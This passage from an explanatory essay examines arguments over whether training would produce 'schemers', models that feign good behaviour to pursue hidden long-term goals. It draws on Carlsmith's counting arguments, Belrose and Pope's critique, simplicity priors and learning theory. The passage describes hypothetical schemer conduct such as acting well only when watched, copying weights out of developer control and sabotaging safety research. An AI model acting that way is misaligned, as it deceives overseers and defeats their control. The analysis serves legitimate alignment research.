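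Carlsmith tentatively suggests that in such a network, schemers might be worse at their tasks. He imagines two equally clever people stacking bricks in a desert for a million years, one because he loves stacking bricks and the other because he will get money for paperclips at the end. The one who loves it has probably picked up many small preferences about bricks that make him better at the job. But people do plenty of things well for money, and Carlsmith puts little weight on the analogy.

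More recent accounts also start from the idea that training can favour models with different goals equally. A 2025 post by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, compares several proposed motivations for advanced AIs, including reward and an almost arbitrary long-term goal, and points out that reinforcement learning would favour the behaviour that each produces. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) likewise treats the choice between such goals as a matter of inductive biases. One such bias is a tendency to learn robust, high-level concepts, and the paper suggests that goals built from these concepts would extend over longer periods. It concludes that this route to scheming ranges from "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the model's inductive biases and on where people use it.

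## Does the number of possible schemers make scheming likely?

Hubinger's simplicity argument requires only one very simple long-term goal for training to settle on. Another argument for expecting schemers starts from the observation that a great many goals would give a model a reason to scheme, while only a few would make it do well in training for some other reason. This argument doesn't rely on simplicity.

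### Carlsmith's two counting arguments

Carlsmith explains the *counting argument* with an agent that earns reward for collecting gold coins during an episode of training. He compares only models that would get high reward:

1. A model that isn't a schemer needs a fairly specific goal. It has to want gold coins in this episode, or the reward itself, or something that nearly always comes with the coins.
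2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. It might want paperclips over all time, or staples, or happiness, and each of these gives it a reason to collect coins for now.
3. In this sense, more possible schemers than non-schemers do well in training.
4. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

The argument assumes that scheming is a good way to pursue long-term goals, but it may not be if training keeps changing a schemer's goal.

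An older, simpler worry is that far more goals are misaligned than aligned, so designers have a small target to hit. Carlsmith points out that this leaves out how hard designers are trying to hit it. Most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, but people still build cars. The counting argument partly accounts for this, since its claim is only that most of the models training hasn't ruled out are schemers.

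In what Carlsmith calls the *strict* counting argument, one concludes directly from the larger number of possible schemers that training will probably produce one. This would follow if training were equally likely to end at any model that gets high reward. But schemers and non-schemers differ in ways that might matter to training, and he doubts that equal chances are a good approximation.

Carlsmith compares the question to guessing where Bob went for dinner in a town with ten Chinese restaurants for every Mexican one. If Bob picks a restaurant at random, he probably ate Chinese food. If he chooses a cuisine first and prefers Mexican, the ten-to-one ratio hardly matters. Someone who doesn't know which cuisine Bob prefers might reasonably spread their guesses over cuisines instead of restaurants. Carlsmith thinks the number of restaurants still matters somewhat, because a town with more Chinese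 restaurants probably also has a wider range of quality among them.

Training might not produce a schemer even if schemer-like goals vastly outnumber the other goals that get high reward. Suppose there are $2^{100}$ schemer-like goals for every other such goal, a ratio Carlsmith made up for illustration, and that one step of gradient descent can halve the number of goals in play. Then 100 steps' worth of selection is enough to offset that ratio, and Carlsmith understands that a very large training run may involve more than a million steps.

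However, a halving changes the odds only if it affects schemers and non-schemers differently. Eliminating models that give wrong answers removes both alike, so the odds stay the same. If both behave perfectly, their answers don't distinguish them, and training needs some other difference to act on. Carlsmith's main candidate is the extra reasoning that a schemer has to do.

The version that persuades Carlsmith is the *hazy* counting argument. There seem to be many ways for a model to be a schemer and get high reward, so the possibility that training selects one deserves substantial weight unless there is a strong reason to think it won't. The number of ways still matters. Carlsmith wouldn't give much weight to the possibility that a model behaves well in training because it wants the lab's staff to get raises, since only one peculiar goal leads to it. He admits that the argument is informal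 and unprincipled, and he would like someone to break it into parts that can be examined separately.

### The overfitting parallel

In 2024, Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. They began with a parody. A network *overfits* if it fits its training examples but fails on new ones. More networks overfit than generalise, because a network that generalises has to compute a fairly specific function, while one that overfits can do almost anything on new examples. So, other things equal, we should expect training to produce a network that overfits.

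Their example is a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 sums. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible answers, so the number of functions that get all 992 training sums right has about 430 million digits. Only about one in $10^{185{,}000{,}000}$ of these functions also gets at least half of the other sums right. The network did generalise to sums it hadn't seen, which would practically never happen if training picked evenly among these functions.

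Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Tom Goldstein and colleagues found such networks by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a set of held-out examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data but scored below 53% on held-out data, where guessing would score 50%. A network trained normally scored 98.5%. Many of the bad networks had parameters close to those of the good one, so gradient descent could have reached them but didn't.

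The parody also implies that larger networks should overfit more, because they can represent more functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better, and that they never generalise worse when the starting weights and step sizes are suitably scaled.

This is a strong objection to the strict argument, although Carlsmith had already declined to rely on that argument. Belrose and Pope think the hazy argument fails in the same way. A network can overfit in many ways and still do well in training, so by the same reasoning we should have given substantial weight to overfitting, but it turned out not to happen.

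### What counts as one possibility?

Belrose and Pope trace the mistake to the *principle of indifference*, the rule that one should give every possible outcome the same probability unless there is a reason to favour some of them. The rule works for dice only because people make dice to land on each side equally often. It also gives different answers depending on how one divides up the outcomes, so if the only two outcomes are that an event happens or that it doesn't, every event is 50% likely.

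The best-known illustration is Bertrand's paradox, which concerns an equilateral triangle with its corners on a circle and a random chord of that circle. The probability that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing its two endpoints uniformly around the circle gives 1/3. Choosing a point uniformly along a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2. Choosing the chord's midpoint uniformly inside the circle gives 1/4. Each method spreads probability evenly, but over a different set of possibilities.

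The same problem arises with goals. Carlsmith sorts models that do well in training into four kinds: training saints, reward seekers, models like the original CoinRun agent, and schemers. The chance of scheming is 25% if each kind is equally likely, but close to 100% if each goal is. Choosing whether to count kinds or goals is like choosing whether to count cuisines or restaurants in the restaurant example.

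Some philosophers defend the principle of indifference by restricting it. Michael Huemer suggests applying it only to whatever explains the other variables. If a model stores its goal in a separate slot, and that goal explains its behaviour, we could assign equal probability to each possible goal but not to each possible behaviour. That would allow the counting argument for scheming while blocking the parody, which counts behaviours.

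Belrose and Pope reject this view of goals, which they call *goal realism*. They think a network learns many rules of thumb that apply in different contexts, and that "goal" is a label people use for patterns in the resulting behaviour. A separate goal slot would also be inefficient, because the rest of the network would have to keep information useful for every possible goal instead of specialising in the one that training rewards.

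Belrose and Pope add that a goal inside a system may not be the goal of the whole system. Suppose a hospital planner uses a language model to propose many plans for an operation and a classifier to estimate how likely each plan is to lead to a malpractice lawsuit, then picks the plan with the lowest score. With enough proposals, they expect the winner to be an odd plan that the classifier wrongly scores as low-risk, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating, rather than a plan to blackmail the management into cancelling all surgery. This seems plausible for a classifier trained on old hospital plans. It is less clear for a model that reasons about its own situation, which the arguments for scheming assume.

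Carlsmith answered that goals explain human behaviour in a fairly ordinary way. Someone buys a plane ticket to New York because they want to go there, and they can represent both the goal and how the ticket serves it. If AIs plan like that, he thinks they have goals in a strong enough sense for scheming. He agrees that scheming would be a much stranger hypothesis if AIs had goals only as a convenient way for people to describe them. Rejecting goal realism removes one justification for spreading probability evenly over goals, but even without it, a schemer and a saint would still act differently when given an opportunity to seize power.

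### Does the lesson carry over to scheming?

Carlsmith also denied that the failure of the parody tells us much about scheming. In his extended version of the story about Bob, the town also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room, and we learn that Bob spent an afternoon playing golf. A guess based on numbers would have been wrong about the afternoon, but it isn't obvious that this should make us doubt that he went to one of the town's many Chinese restaurants for dinner.

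Carlsmith thinks it would have been reasonable, before anyone had trained large networks, to give substantial weight to overfitting. The fact that networks don't overfit shows that training favours some kinds of model, but not which kinds or whether schemers are among them. The leading candidate is a bias towards simple functions. That would explain why networks can learn to add, but by the simplicity argument it might favour schemers. Another candidate is a bias towards models that behave the same way on new data as on old data. It isn't clear that this would rule out schemers either, since a schemer pursues the same long-term goal throughout.

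He also asked what should replace the principle of indifference. If one of a town's 1,000 residents is the murderer and we know nothing else, a probability of about 1/1,000 for each resident seems sensible, even though nobody designed the town to give them equal chances of being the murderer. Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't explain how to reason in such cases.

Commenters argued that overfitting also differs from scheming in another way. Engineers put a lot of work into getting networks to generalise, and early attempts presumably often failed. Their eventual success doesn't show that overfitting was unreasonable to expect, and nobody has equally well-tested techniques against scheming. This argument has some merit. Mingard and colleagues got networks that generalised much worse just by widening the spread of the starting weights, so good generalisation depends on choices that someone had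 to get right. But engineering work doesn't explain why larger networks usually overfit less, which many people did not expect. The bias towards functions that generalise seems to be partly something people discovered and partly a result of their engineering.

Engineers could also see when they had failed to prevent overfitting, by testing the network on examples held out of training. A schemer would pass that test, since it behaves well whenever it thinks it is being watched. So even if the same amount of effort would be enough to prevent scheming, engineers would have much less feedback to guide them.

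Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, against Carlsmith's 25%. Refuting an argument for scheming isn't enough to justify a figure that low. That also takes evidence that training disfavours schemers, and they sketch some. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change a little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to subtle evidence that it could now escape. This is a better kind of argument because it is about which functions training tends to produce, but they give it only a few sentences.

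Carlsmith also has two arguments that depend on the route training takes. In one, a model acquires a long-term goal early on, for reasons unrelated to scheming, and starts to scheme once it understands its situation. In the other, a model's goal doesn't yet earn full reward, and training searches for a small change that would fix this. Because so many goals lead to scheming, one of them may be only a small change away. This second argument relies partly on the number of such goals, but it also requires a view about which goals training can reach by small steps.

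### A count needs a measure

Alex Turner, an AI researcher who had read a draft of the essay, thought that to predict what training will produce, we should ask how much of the space of parameters leads to scheming, not how many scheming functions there are. Many different settings of a network's parameters compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. He concluded that the published counting arguments give almost no evidence that ordinary language-model training will produce schemers. He didn't claim that scheming is impossible, and his conclusion didn't cover AIs that developers deliberately train to pursue goals on their own.

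Hubinger agreed that counting functions is a mistake, but said he had never meant to do so. He explained the difference between counting functions and counting programs with a dataset whose points lie on a straight line. Only one function is the line itself, while countless functions memorise the points and do something arbitrary elsewhere. But countless programs compute the line, because one can add comments and other useless code to any of them.

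As an example with invented numbers, suppose that programs are 10,000 bits long, that the rule for the line takes 100 bits, and that storing the points takes 1,000. Programs that use the rule have 9,900 bits free, so there are $2^{9900}$ of them. Programs that store the points have 9,000 bits free, so there are $2^{9000}$ of them, even if all the free bits go into choosing what to do on other inputs. Programs for the line are $2^{900}$ times more common. Counting programs predicts that the network will generalise, so the parody fails.

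Steven Byrnes, in a comment on the essay, used the same idea to argue that counting and simplicity are "two sides of the same coin". There are many more possible goals than the one goal of being helpful, and a program that leaves its goal unspecified is shorter than one that specifies helpfulness. Suppose the goal takes up 30 bits and only one setting of those bits gives the goal the designers want. There are about a billion other settings, and if every one of them leads to a schemer that behaves well in training, the odds are about a billion to one in favor of schemers. But if the reasoning that makes a model scheme needs 40 extra bits, the odds are about a thousand to one against them. Counting programs this way turns the counting argument back into the simplicity argument, with the same uncertainties.

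In general, let $N_S$ be the number of schemers that do well in training and $N_O$ the number of other models that do. Let $\bar p_S$ and $\bar p_O$ be the average probability that training ends at any one model of each kind. Then the odds of getting a schemer are

$$\frac{P(\text{schemer})}{P(\text{other})} = \frac{N_S}{N_O} \times \frac{\bar p_S}{\bar p_O}$$

The strict counting argument assumes that the last fraction is 1, meaning that an individual schemer is on average as likely as an individual non-schemer. If there are $2^{100}$ schemers for every non-schemer but each schemer is $2^{100}$ times less likely, training is equally likely to produce a schemer or a non-schemer. The probabilities of individual models form a *measure*, which comes from the inductive bias, given the training data. Someone who knew every model's probability could add up the schemers' probabilities, and the number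 of schemers would be no further evidence.

Carlsmith notes in a footnote that there seem to be infinitely many possible goals, so "more schemers" has no meaning without a measure. He adds that a real computer can store only finitely many parameter settings, which would allow a literal count. But counting each setting once is also a choice of measure, and not obviously a good one. In Mingard and colleagues' experiment, the networks with narrowly and widely spread starting weights had the same architecture and could therefore represent the same functions. A plain count would have predicted the same result for both, but they behaved very differently.

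When models have the same loss, the inductive bias determines which one training produces, so treating them as equally likely is a guess about that bias. Indifference is still tempting if the training objective is only the loss, because a schemer and a saint that behave identically then get the same score. Someone who regards the inductive bias as an unknown extra might therefore consider each individual model equally likely.

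Hubinger conceded that nobody understands the parameter space of neural networks well enough to do the count properly. Turner took this as a reason to set the argument aside until someone can. Others thought several rough measures with the same result would still be some evidence, which is reasonable if the measures don't all share a mistake.

### "Many ways to perform well in training"

A version of the dispute came up again around *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares that argues that building superintelligent AI with anything like current methods would kill everyone. According to the book's website, an AI might pursue something other than what its designers trained it to pursue because there are many ways to perform well in training. An AI trained to paint a barn red may not care about red barns, and may instead have come to like smooth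 arm movements, approving looks, bright colours, or a mixture of such things.

Critics objected that this reasoning would rule out too much. *counting arguments and ai*, a blog essay, compares it to the No Free Lunch theorems, which imply that no learning method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. Taken at face value, the argument would also show that a phone's autocorrect can't work. One commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay made a similar point about CoinRun. A huge number of strange goals fit the levels in which the coin had moved, but the agent learned to go for the coin, presumably because the strange goals were more complicated. He thought that people who want to stop the development of superintelligence should drop the argument, since bad reasoning for a true conclusion won't persuade anyone who knows the technology.

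Defenders replied that a preference for simple functions doesn't remove the problem, because many simple functions might fit the training data and the designers may not know which data would rule out the unwanted ones. They also argued that CoinRun is a poor guide to more capable AIs. The CoinRun agent couldn't scheme, so moving the coin was enough to expose a wrong goal. Byrnes wrote that if a model can scheme, its behavior in training is compatible with any goal. He accepted that counting arguments are negligible evidence if scheming is impossible for other reasons.

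In 2026 a critic applied Bertrand's paradox to the counting argument, and the discussion that followed got closer to the real disagreement. One reply was that an AI, unlike the random chord in the paradox, comes from a definite space of possibilities, such as all the possible weight settings of an enormous network. The reply held that some of these settings would produce a superintelligence, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly, and any probabilities that made friendliness common would need a lot of very specific information built into them.

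The critic answered with an analogy from biology. He supposed that only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. Yet evolution produces legs easily, because it doesn't draw DNA at random. He accepted that counting gives some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how people actually train these systems. He also thought nobody knows how hard it is to build a process that reliably selects AIs that won't kill us.

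Legs, however, visibly affect how well an animal does. Training can likewise select for friendly behaviour, and already does. But a schemer behaves the same way during training, so training can only select against it on something other than its answers, such as the length of its reasoning or the complexity of its weights.

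## What if simplicity counts as part of the objective?

A schemer and a training saint can give the same answers throughout training, so training can only select between them on some other basis, such as the simplicity of their goals. If simplicity determines which one training produces, one can describe it as part of what training was optimising or as something that interfered. The choice of description depends partly on how simplicity affects training.

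### Two ways for simplicity to matter

Carlsmith distinguishes two ways training could favor simplicity. In the *contributors to reward* frame, training selects only for high reward, but a model with a simpler goal can use the parameters it saves to earn more reward. In the *extra criteria* frame, training selects for both reward and simplicity, so it can favor a simpler model even if simplicity doesn't increase the model's reward.

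The contributors frame has the advantage that we know training selects for reward. It also measures everything in reward, so one can compare how much a simpler goal gains with how much the schemer's extra reasoning loses. Apart from noise and training that stops early, the model that earns the most reward is the one training selects. In the extra criteria frame, one also has to know what the other criteria are and how much weight they have. In that frame, training might even select a model that earns less reward than its rival, much as scientists sometimes prefer a simpler theory that fits the data slightly worse.

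Carlsmith offers *epoch-wise double descent* as a possible example of extra criteria influencing training. A network reaches zero errors on its training data while it still does badly on new data, and after much more training it does well on the new data too. The number of training errors can't explain the improvement, so perhaps the inductive biases needed more time to take effect. But the loss can keep falling after the network stops making training errors, as it does on separable data, so this example isn't decisive.

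Speed can also matter in both ways. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* lists a preference for fast reasoning among the "implicit priors" of training. A commenter objected that slowness can count against a model only by lowering its reward. The reply was that a penalty on long answers does work this way, but a transformer's depth also limits how many sequential steps it can compute, whatever the reward.

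Hubinger told Carlsmith that one can hold the inductive biases fixed and ask which model gets the highest reward, or hold the loss fixed and ask which model the biases favor most. He argued that these two frames are perspectives on the same question, at least "if you get the constants right".

Carlsmith isn't convinced that this makes the choice of frame irrelevant. He imagines a house buyer who optimises very hard for the lowest price but also has some other criteria that nobody understands well. To predict which house they buy, he would look at the prices.

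That is good advice when the prices differ. But the argument for scheming starts from the claim that the schemer and the saint get the same training loss, or close enough that other criteria could decide between them. A buyer choosing between two houses at the same price has only other criteria to go on. If one house costs a dollar more, we need to know how much the buyer would pay for a nicer kitchen.

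### Adding simplicity to the loss

One can write that willingness to pay into a formula. Let $L(\theta)$ be the loss of a model with parameters $\theta$ and $C(\theta)$ its complexity, and define

$$J(\theta) = L(\theta) + \lambda\, C(\theta)$$

The number $\lambda$ is an exchange rate. It states how much extra loss training will accept to save one unit of complexity. The formula looks like the loss with a penalty on large weights, except that here $C$ needn't appear anywhere in the training code. Assume for now that training does pick the model with the lowest $J$. (Whether any fixed function like this describes real training is a separate question.) Training then prefers the schemer to the saint when

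$$\lambda\,\big(C_{\text{saint}} - C_{\text{schemer}}\big) > L_{\text{schemer}} - L_{\text{saint}}$$

If a schemer is simpler than a non-scheming model and both have exactly the same loss, any positive $\lambda$ makes the objective favor the schemer. If scheming slightly reduces the model's performance, the result depends on the size of $\lambda$.

The formula is a stronger claim than Hubinger's duality. In an invented example, model A has loss 0 and complexity 10, B has loss 0.6 and complexity 5, and C has loss 1 and complexity 0. B has the lowest loss among models with complexity at most 5, and the lowest complexity among models with loss at most 0.6, so these two problems are dual, as Hubinger said. But no value of $\lambda$ makes B the best on $J$, because B beats A only if $\lambda$ is above 0.12 and beats C only if $\lambda$ is below 0.08.

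*Position: Adopt Constraints Over Fixed Penalties in Deep Learning* (2025) explains why this happens. Minimizing a fixed weighted sum can't reach points on the non-convex parts of a trade-off curve. Nothing guarantees that the curve is convex for neural networks, so "the constants" may not exist even if training trades loss against simplicity in some consistent way.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) points out that any probability distribution can count as a simplicity bias, because one can always design a code that gives the most likely things the shortest descriptions. Carlsmith's objection to calling things simple because they are likely therefore applies to $J$ too, so $C$ has to be a quantity that someone could measure before seeing what training prefers.

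### What 50 bits would buy

Suppose, for illustration, that the schemer's goal saves 50 bits, Carlsmith's upper estimate from counting pointers to concepts. Suppose also that training works like Bayesian inference, where each extra bit halves a model's initial probability and the data then raise or lower that probability according to how well the model predicts them.

Language models usually train on the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct next token (a word or piece of a word). With natural logarithms, the unit is the *nat*, and one bit is about 0.693 nats. A saving of 50 bits is therefore worth

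$$50 \times \ln 2 \approx 34.7 \text{ nats}$$

Over $10^9$ training tokens, the schemer loses this advantage if its average loss is higher than the saint's by

$$\frac{34.7}{10^9} \approx 3.5 \times 10^{-8} \text{ nats per token}$$

Fifty bits is a tiny amount over a billion tokens. The schemer would lose its whole 50-bit advantage if it gave the correct token half the probability that the saint did on just 50 of those tokens and matched the saint everywhere else. Carlsmith guessed that deciding to behave well might take 0.1% of a schemer's computation. If diverting that computation raised the average loss by even a ten-millionth of a nat per token, the total loss over a billion tokens would rise by 100 nats, or about 144 bits, almost three times the schemer's advantage.

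So on these assumptions an advantage of $2^{50}$ to one, which looked overwhelming, would not survive a performance cost too small for anyone to notice. But the assumptions are strong:

- The calculation treats every token as a separate piece of evidence that counts in full. Real training text contains a lot of repetition, and gradient descent does not add up evidence the way Bayesian inference does.
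- It takes the halving rule for granted. Carlsmith explicitly declines to assume that training selects models in proportion to their simplicity.
- It assumes that scheming costs something. If the extra reasoning uses capacity that would otherwise sit idle, the difference in loss is zero, and no amount of data of that kind will use up the 50 bits.
- It needs a loss that is a log-probability. A unit of reward has no fixed meaning in nats, and most worries about scheming concern models trained with rewards.

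*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) partly addresses the last limitation. It derives a formula that trades simplicity against regret, the shortfall from the best possible reward, just as the formulas for prediction trade simplicity against loss. But doubling all the rewards would double the regret, so the exchange rate between simplicity and regret depends on the scale of the rewards.

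### An exchange rate that falls as data grow

In the illustration, $\lambda$ was $\ln 2$ divided by the number of tokens, so it shrinks as training gets longer. Singular learning theory makes a similar prediction without assuming a code in which every bit halves the probability. It gives the score mentioned earlier, $n\ell + c\log n$, where $\ell$ is the average loss and $n$ the number of examples. The complexity $c$ is the *learning coefficient*. Dividing by $n$ turns the score into a version of $J$:

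$$\ell + \frac{\log n}{n}\, c$$

The score approximates the *free energy*, the negative logarithm of the total probability in a region of parameters. A region can have a large total because the models in it fit well, or because it contains many parameter settings that fit almost as well as the best one. The learning coefficient is low in regions with many such settings. In ordinary statistical models with $d$ parameters, it equals $d/2$. According to *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction for mathematicians, it is smaller whenever a whole curve or surface of parameters is optimal, as happens in neural networks.

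The estimate depends considerably on the choice of complexity measure. Suppose the schemer saves 50 parameters, each worth half a unit of $c$, as in an ordinary model. In a neural network the saving could well be smaller. The table gives the extra loss per token that would cancel the schemer's advantage under each measure.

| Training tokens | Saving of 50 bits | Saving of 25 in $c$ |
|---|---|---|
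| $10^6$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-4}$ |
| $10^9$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-8}$ | $5.2 \times 10^{-7}$ |
| $10^{12}$ | $3.5 \times 10^{-11}$ | $6.9 \times 10^{-10}$ |

At a billion tokens, the second allowance is 15 times the first. A fixed number of bits stays the same as $n$ grows, while an advantage in $c$ grows with $\log n$, though much more slowly than the penalty for a worse fit.

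Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues turn this into a condition. Let the simpler solution have a learning coefficient lower by $\Delta c$ and an average loss higher by $\Delta \ell$. Ignoring smaller terms, Bayesian inference prefers the simpler solution as long as

$$\frac{n}{\log n} < \frac{\Delta c}{\Delta \ell}$$

With $\Delta c = 25$ and an extra loss of a millionth of a nat per token, the schemer is favoured until about 500 million tokens, after which the saint is favoured. Without any extra loss, the schemer is always favoured, and more data make the problem worse because the odds in its favour grow like $n^{\Delta c}$.

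Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues worry about the first of these situations in the case of human values. They imagine designers who write a constitution and thousands of pages of specifications that together determine one way of behaving. A shortcut may follow the specifications on most inputs but miss the edge cases, with slightly higher loss and much lower complexity. They add that pruning and quantisation, which shrink a finished model to run on smaller devices, also give up some performance for lower complexity and could make the problem worse.

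Their shortcut needn't be a schemer and might just be a model that learned a crude version of the rules. The argument is useful here because it doesn't depend on a tie in loss between models. Training can fail to reach a minimiser of the loss even when all the conditions that defined outer alignment in terms of minimisers hold.

The formula is only approximate, even for Bayesian inference. *Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (2024) includes two further terms, one of which grows like $\log\log n$, and *Programs as Singularities* (2025) says that such lower-order terms may matter a good deal. Whether the theory also predicts the solutions that gradient descent selects was still a central open question as of September 2026, according to *Math for AI safety*.

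### The same schemer under two labels

Suppose training ends with a schemer because its simplicity outweighed a slightly higher loss. If the objective is the loss, the designers chose it well, since the saint scored better, but training still produced a model with a different goal, so this is an inner failure. If the objective is $J$, this is an outer failure, because training found the model that $J$ ranks first and the designers don't want that model.

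The calculation that predicted the schemer is the same under both descriptions, so switching from one to the other shouldn't change anyone's estimate of how likely scheming is.

The labels also depend on why training selected the schemer and on which data define the loss. Wentworth judged a loss by the models that score best on the training data, while Hubinger used the models that score best on all data. The next table compares only a schemer and an aligned saint, and assumes that the reward is right in every situation, including deployment.

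| Why training chose the schemer | Loss, training data (Wentworth) | Loss, all data (Hubinger) | $J$, training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal loss, simpler goal | outer | inner | outer |
| Slightly higher loss, simpler goal | inner | inner | outer |
| Slightly lower loss, thanks to spare parameters | outer | inner | outer |

In the last row, the contributors frame, the schemer ranks first in training on the loss alone, so Wentworth's definition classifies the failure as outer even if simplicity isn't counted as part of the objective. Hubinger's definition classifies the failure as inner in every case, as it does for deception in general.

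Adding simplicity to the objective would not change Hubinger's conclusion much. His definition assumes infinite data, and in the formulas above the exchange rate goes to zero as $n$ grows. In that limit, $J$ ranks any two models with different losses the same way the loss does. His definition therefore leaves simplicity out even if we want to include it, unless its weight stays fixed as the data grows, as it does with an explicit penalty added to the average loss.

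If we relabel the training objective as $J$, almost every model would count as inner misaligned, so the term would no longer pick out schemers. Inner alignment is a match between the model's goal and the training objective. A schemer that wants paperclips wants neither reward nor simplicity, so its goal matches neither the loss nor $J$. But the goal of a saint that wants only gold coins doesn't match $J$ either, since the saint doesn't want to be simple.

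### What does change

The two descriptions agree on what training will produce, but they direct attention to different things.

If the objective is the loss alone, it is natural to treat schemers and saints as tied and look for some other reason to favour one of them. Under $J$ they hardly ever tie, because two models with the same loss usually differ in complexity. Which one training favours depends on that difference and on $\lambda$, so anyone who claims that training will or won't produce schemers needs to estimate both.

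Even the tie on reward is only approximate. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a schemer might give up some reward to copy its weights out of the developer's control, or to do deliberately poor work on safety research. It might also mistake a trap for an opportunity to attack. These lapses would add to the schemer's loss, and at the exchange rates above even rare ones would matter.

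*The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* considers programs scored on both simplicity and speed, with an exchange rate between length and time. A deceptive program with the simplest possible goal is shorter than an honest one but slower, so which scores better depends on the rate. Another deceptive program stores the training goal and checks whether it has left training, for instance by looking for the factors of a number that nobody can yet factor. It is longer and slower than the honest program.

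The post argues that storing a fact is usually more efficient than working it out again, because a search has to consider several wrong candidates on the way. The post describes this as a vague intuition, and the evidence for it, mostly the improvement of chess programs, is indirect. The argument would also fail for a model whose memory lasts across tasks.

If simplicity is part of the objective, designers can try to correct the objective. In the two-weight model, where training from $(0,0)$ ended at $(1,2)$ and the designers wanted $(5,0)$, they could add a small penalty on the second weight alone:

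$$(w_1 + 2w_2 - 5)^2 + \mu\, w_2^2$$

If $\mu$ is positive, the only minimum of this objective is $(5,0)$. The penalty works without new data, but the designers have to know which weight should be small, and nobody knows the equivalent for honesty in a large network.

The usual proposal for preventing schemers is to penalize reasoning. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* suggests giving the model very little time to think at first, and allowing more only if it can't do the task. The honest program should then succeed before the deceptive one has enough time for its extra reasoning. Carlsmith lists similar measures, such as putting models under time pressure and making them plan in writing that people can read. He warns that some of these come close to using less capable models.

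Changing the data addresses a different part of the problem. More examples of the same kind help only if the schemer does slightly worse on them. Even a fast, honest model may still have learned the simplest goal that fits its training, according to the post on speed, which therefore recommends research into training data that makes the designers' intended goal the simplest fit. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues call for a science of this, which they name *patterning*. *Patterning* (2026) takes up the idea, using quantities called susceptibilities to relate changes in the data to structure inside the model.

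The choice of objective also affects who has to check the inductive bias. If the objective is the loss, the people who write the reward can check it on examples, and whoever trains or inspects the model has to deal with the bias. If the objective is $J$, nobody can approve a reward without knowing the architecture, the optimiser and the length of the run, and the reward would need checking again if any of these changed. A reward that led to an aligned model after a trillion tokens might not do so after a billion, because the exchange rate would be about a thousand times higher.

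Developers test a trained model and then decide whether to release it or train it again, and that decision also selects between models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that these tests can catch a model that only wants reward, for example by offering it a high reward for doing something harmful. A schemer is more likely to pass because it wants to be released. On the broadest reading of "objective", $J$ includes the release decision, and a competent schemer may do better on that part than a model that only seeks reward.

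## Can what training prefers be written as one fixed objective?

The combined objective $J$ gave every finished model a score, and we assumed that training produces the model with the lowest one. The score doesn't depend on where training started or what the model learned first. A function that predicts the outcome of training from properties of the finished model alone is a *static objective*. The two-weight model has one when trained from $(0,0)$, because training ends at the smallest weights that fit the data. From most other starting points, training doesn't end at the smallest such weights.

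### A start away from zero

Suppose training starts at $(3, -1)$. The output on the training example $(1, 2)$ is 1, and the right answer is 5. Every update still moves the weights along the direction $(1, 2)$, so they reach zero loss at $(3.8, 0.6)$. The sum of squared weights there is 14.8, compared with 5 for the smallest solution. On the new input $(1, 0)$, this model predicts 3.8, while the model trained from zero predicted 1.

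Gradient descent has gone to the zero-loss point nearest its start. If $w_0$ is the start, the rule is

$$\min_w \; \lVert w - w_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_1 + 2w_2 = 5$$

When $w_0 = (0,0)$, this is the earlier preference for small weights. In general, the implicit objective has to include the starting point $w_0$.

We can defend calling distance from the start an objective, at least for linear models, because the programmers know the start before they train and the same formula works for every start and every dataset of this kind. An objective is useful only if we can state it before the run and it covers many runs. Without these requirements, we could keep adding details, such as the step size, the order of the examples and the moment when training stops, until we had a function that gives 0 to whatever model the run produced and 1 to every other model. That function would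 always be right, but we could write it down only after training.

Programmers usually draw the starting weights at random. Suppose each of the two weights comes from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training changes only the part of the starting weights that affects the prediction on the training example, so the finished models scatter along the line of solutions around $(1, 2)$. Their predictions on $(1, 0)$ have mean 1 and standard deviation about 0.89. Two runs will disagree, but we can calculate the distribution of their predictions in advance.

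### High and low path dependence

Hebbar and Hubinger (2022), in *Path dependence in ML inductive biases*, define *path dependence* as how sensitive a model's behaviour is to the details of training. When path dependence is high, small changes to training can greatly change how the finished model generalises. The parts of the network that form early survive to the end and differ from run to run. When it is low, similar runs produce much the same model, and late training often replaces what the network learned early.

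They call a static objective a "closed form" for the inductive bias. A closed form lets us compare two finished networks that both solve the task and work out which one training is more likely to produce, for example by counting their connections. Without one, we would need a rule for what the network learns in the first tenth of training, then a rule for the next tenth that depends on the first, and so on.

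A static objective needs low path dependence. Suppose two runs with the same loss, data and architecture produce models that behave differently. If the objective ranks one model first, it is wrong about the other run. If it ranks them equally, it doesn't predict which one a run will produce.

Low path dependence isn't quite enough for a fixed objective to capture what training prefers. Carlsmith separates three questions that the term combines: whether a new random start changes the result, whether a slightly different training setup changes it, and whether it matters that training has to build a model piece by piece. Every run might end in the same place only because every run faces the same obstacles. He compares this to evolution, which apparently can't easily produce wheels. A fixed objective that scored animals with wheels highly would mispredict every run of evolution, even if all the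 runs had the same result.

Hebbar and Hubinger list eight such properties, including whether finished models fall into distinct clusters and whether inspecting a model halfway through training predicts how it will turn out. They guess that the properties occur together but say they have no proof, and they stay mostly neutral about which kind of world we live in.

### A hundred copies of BERT

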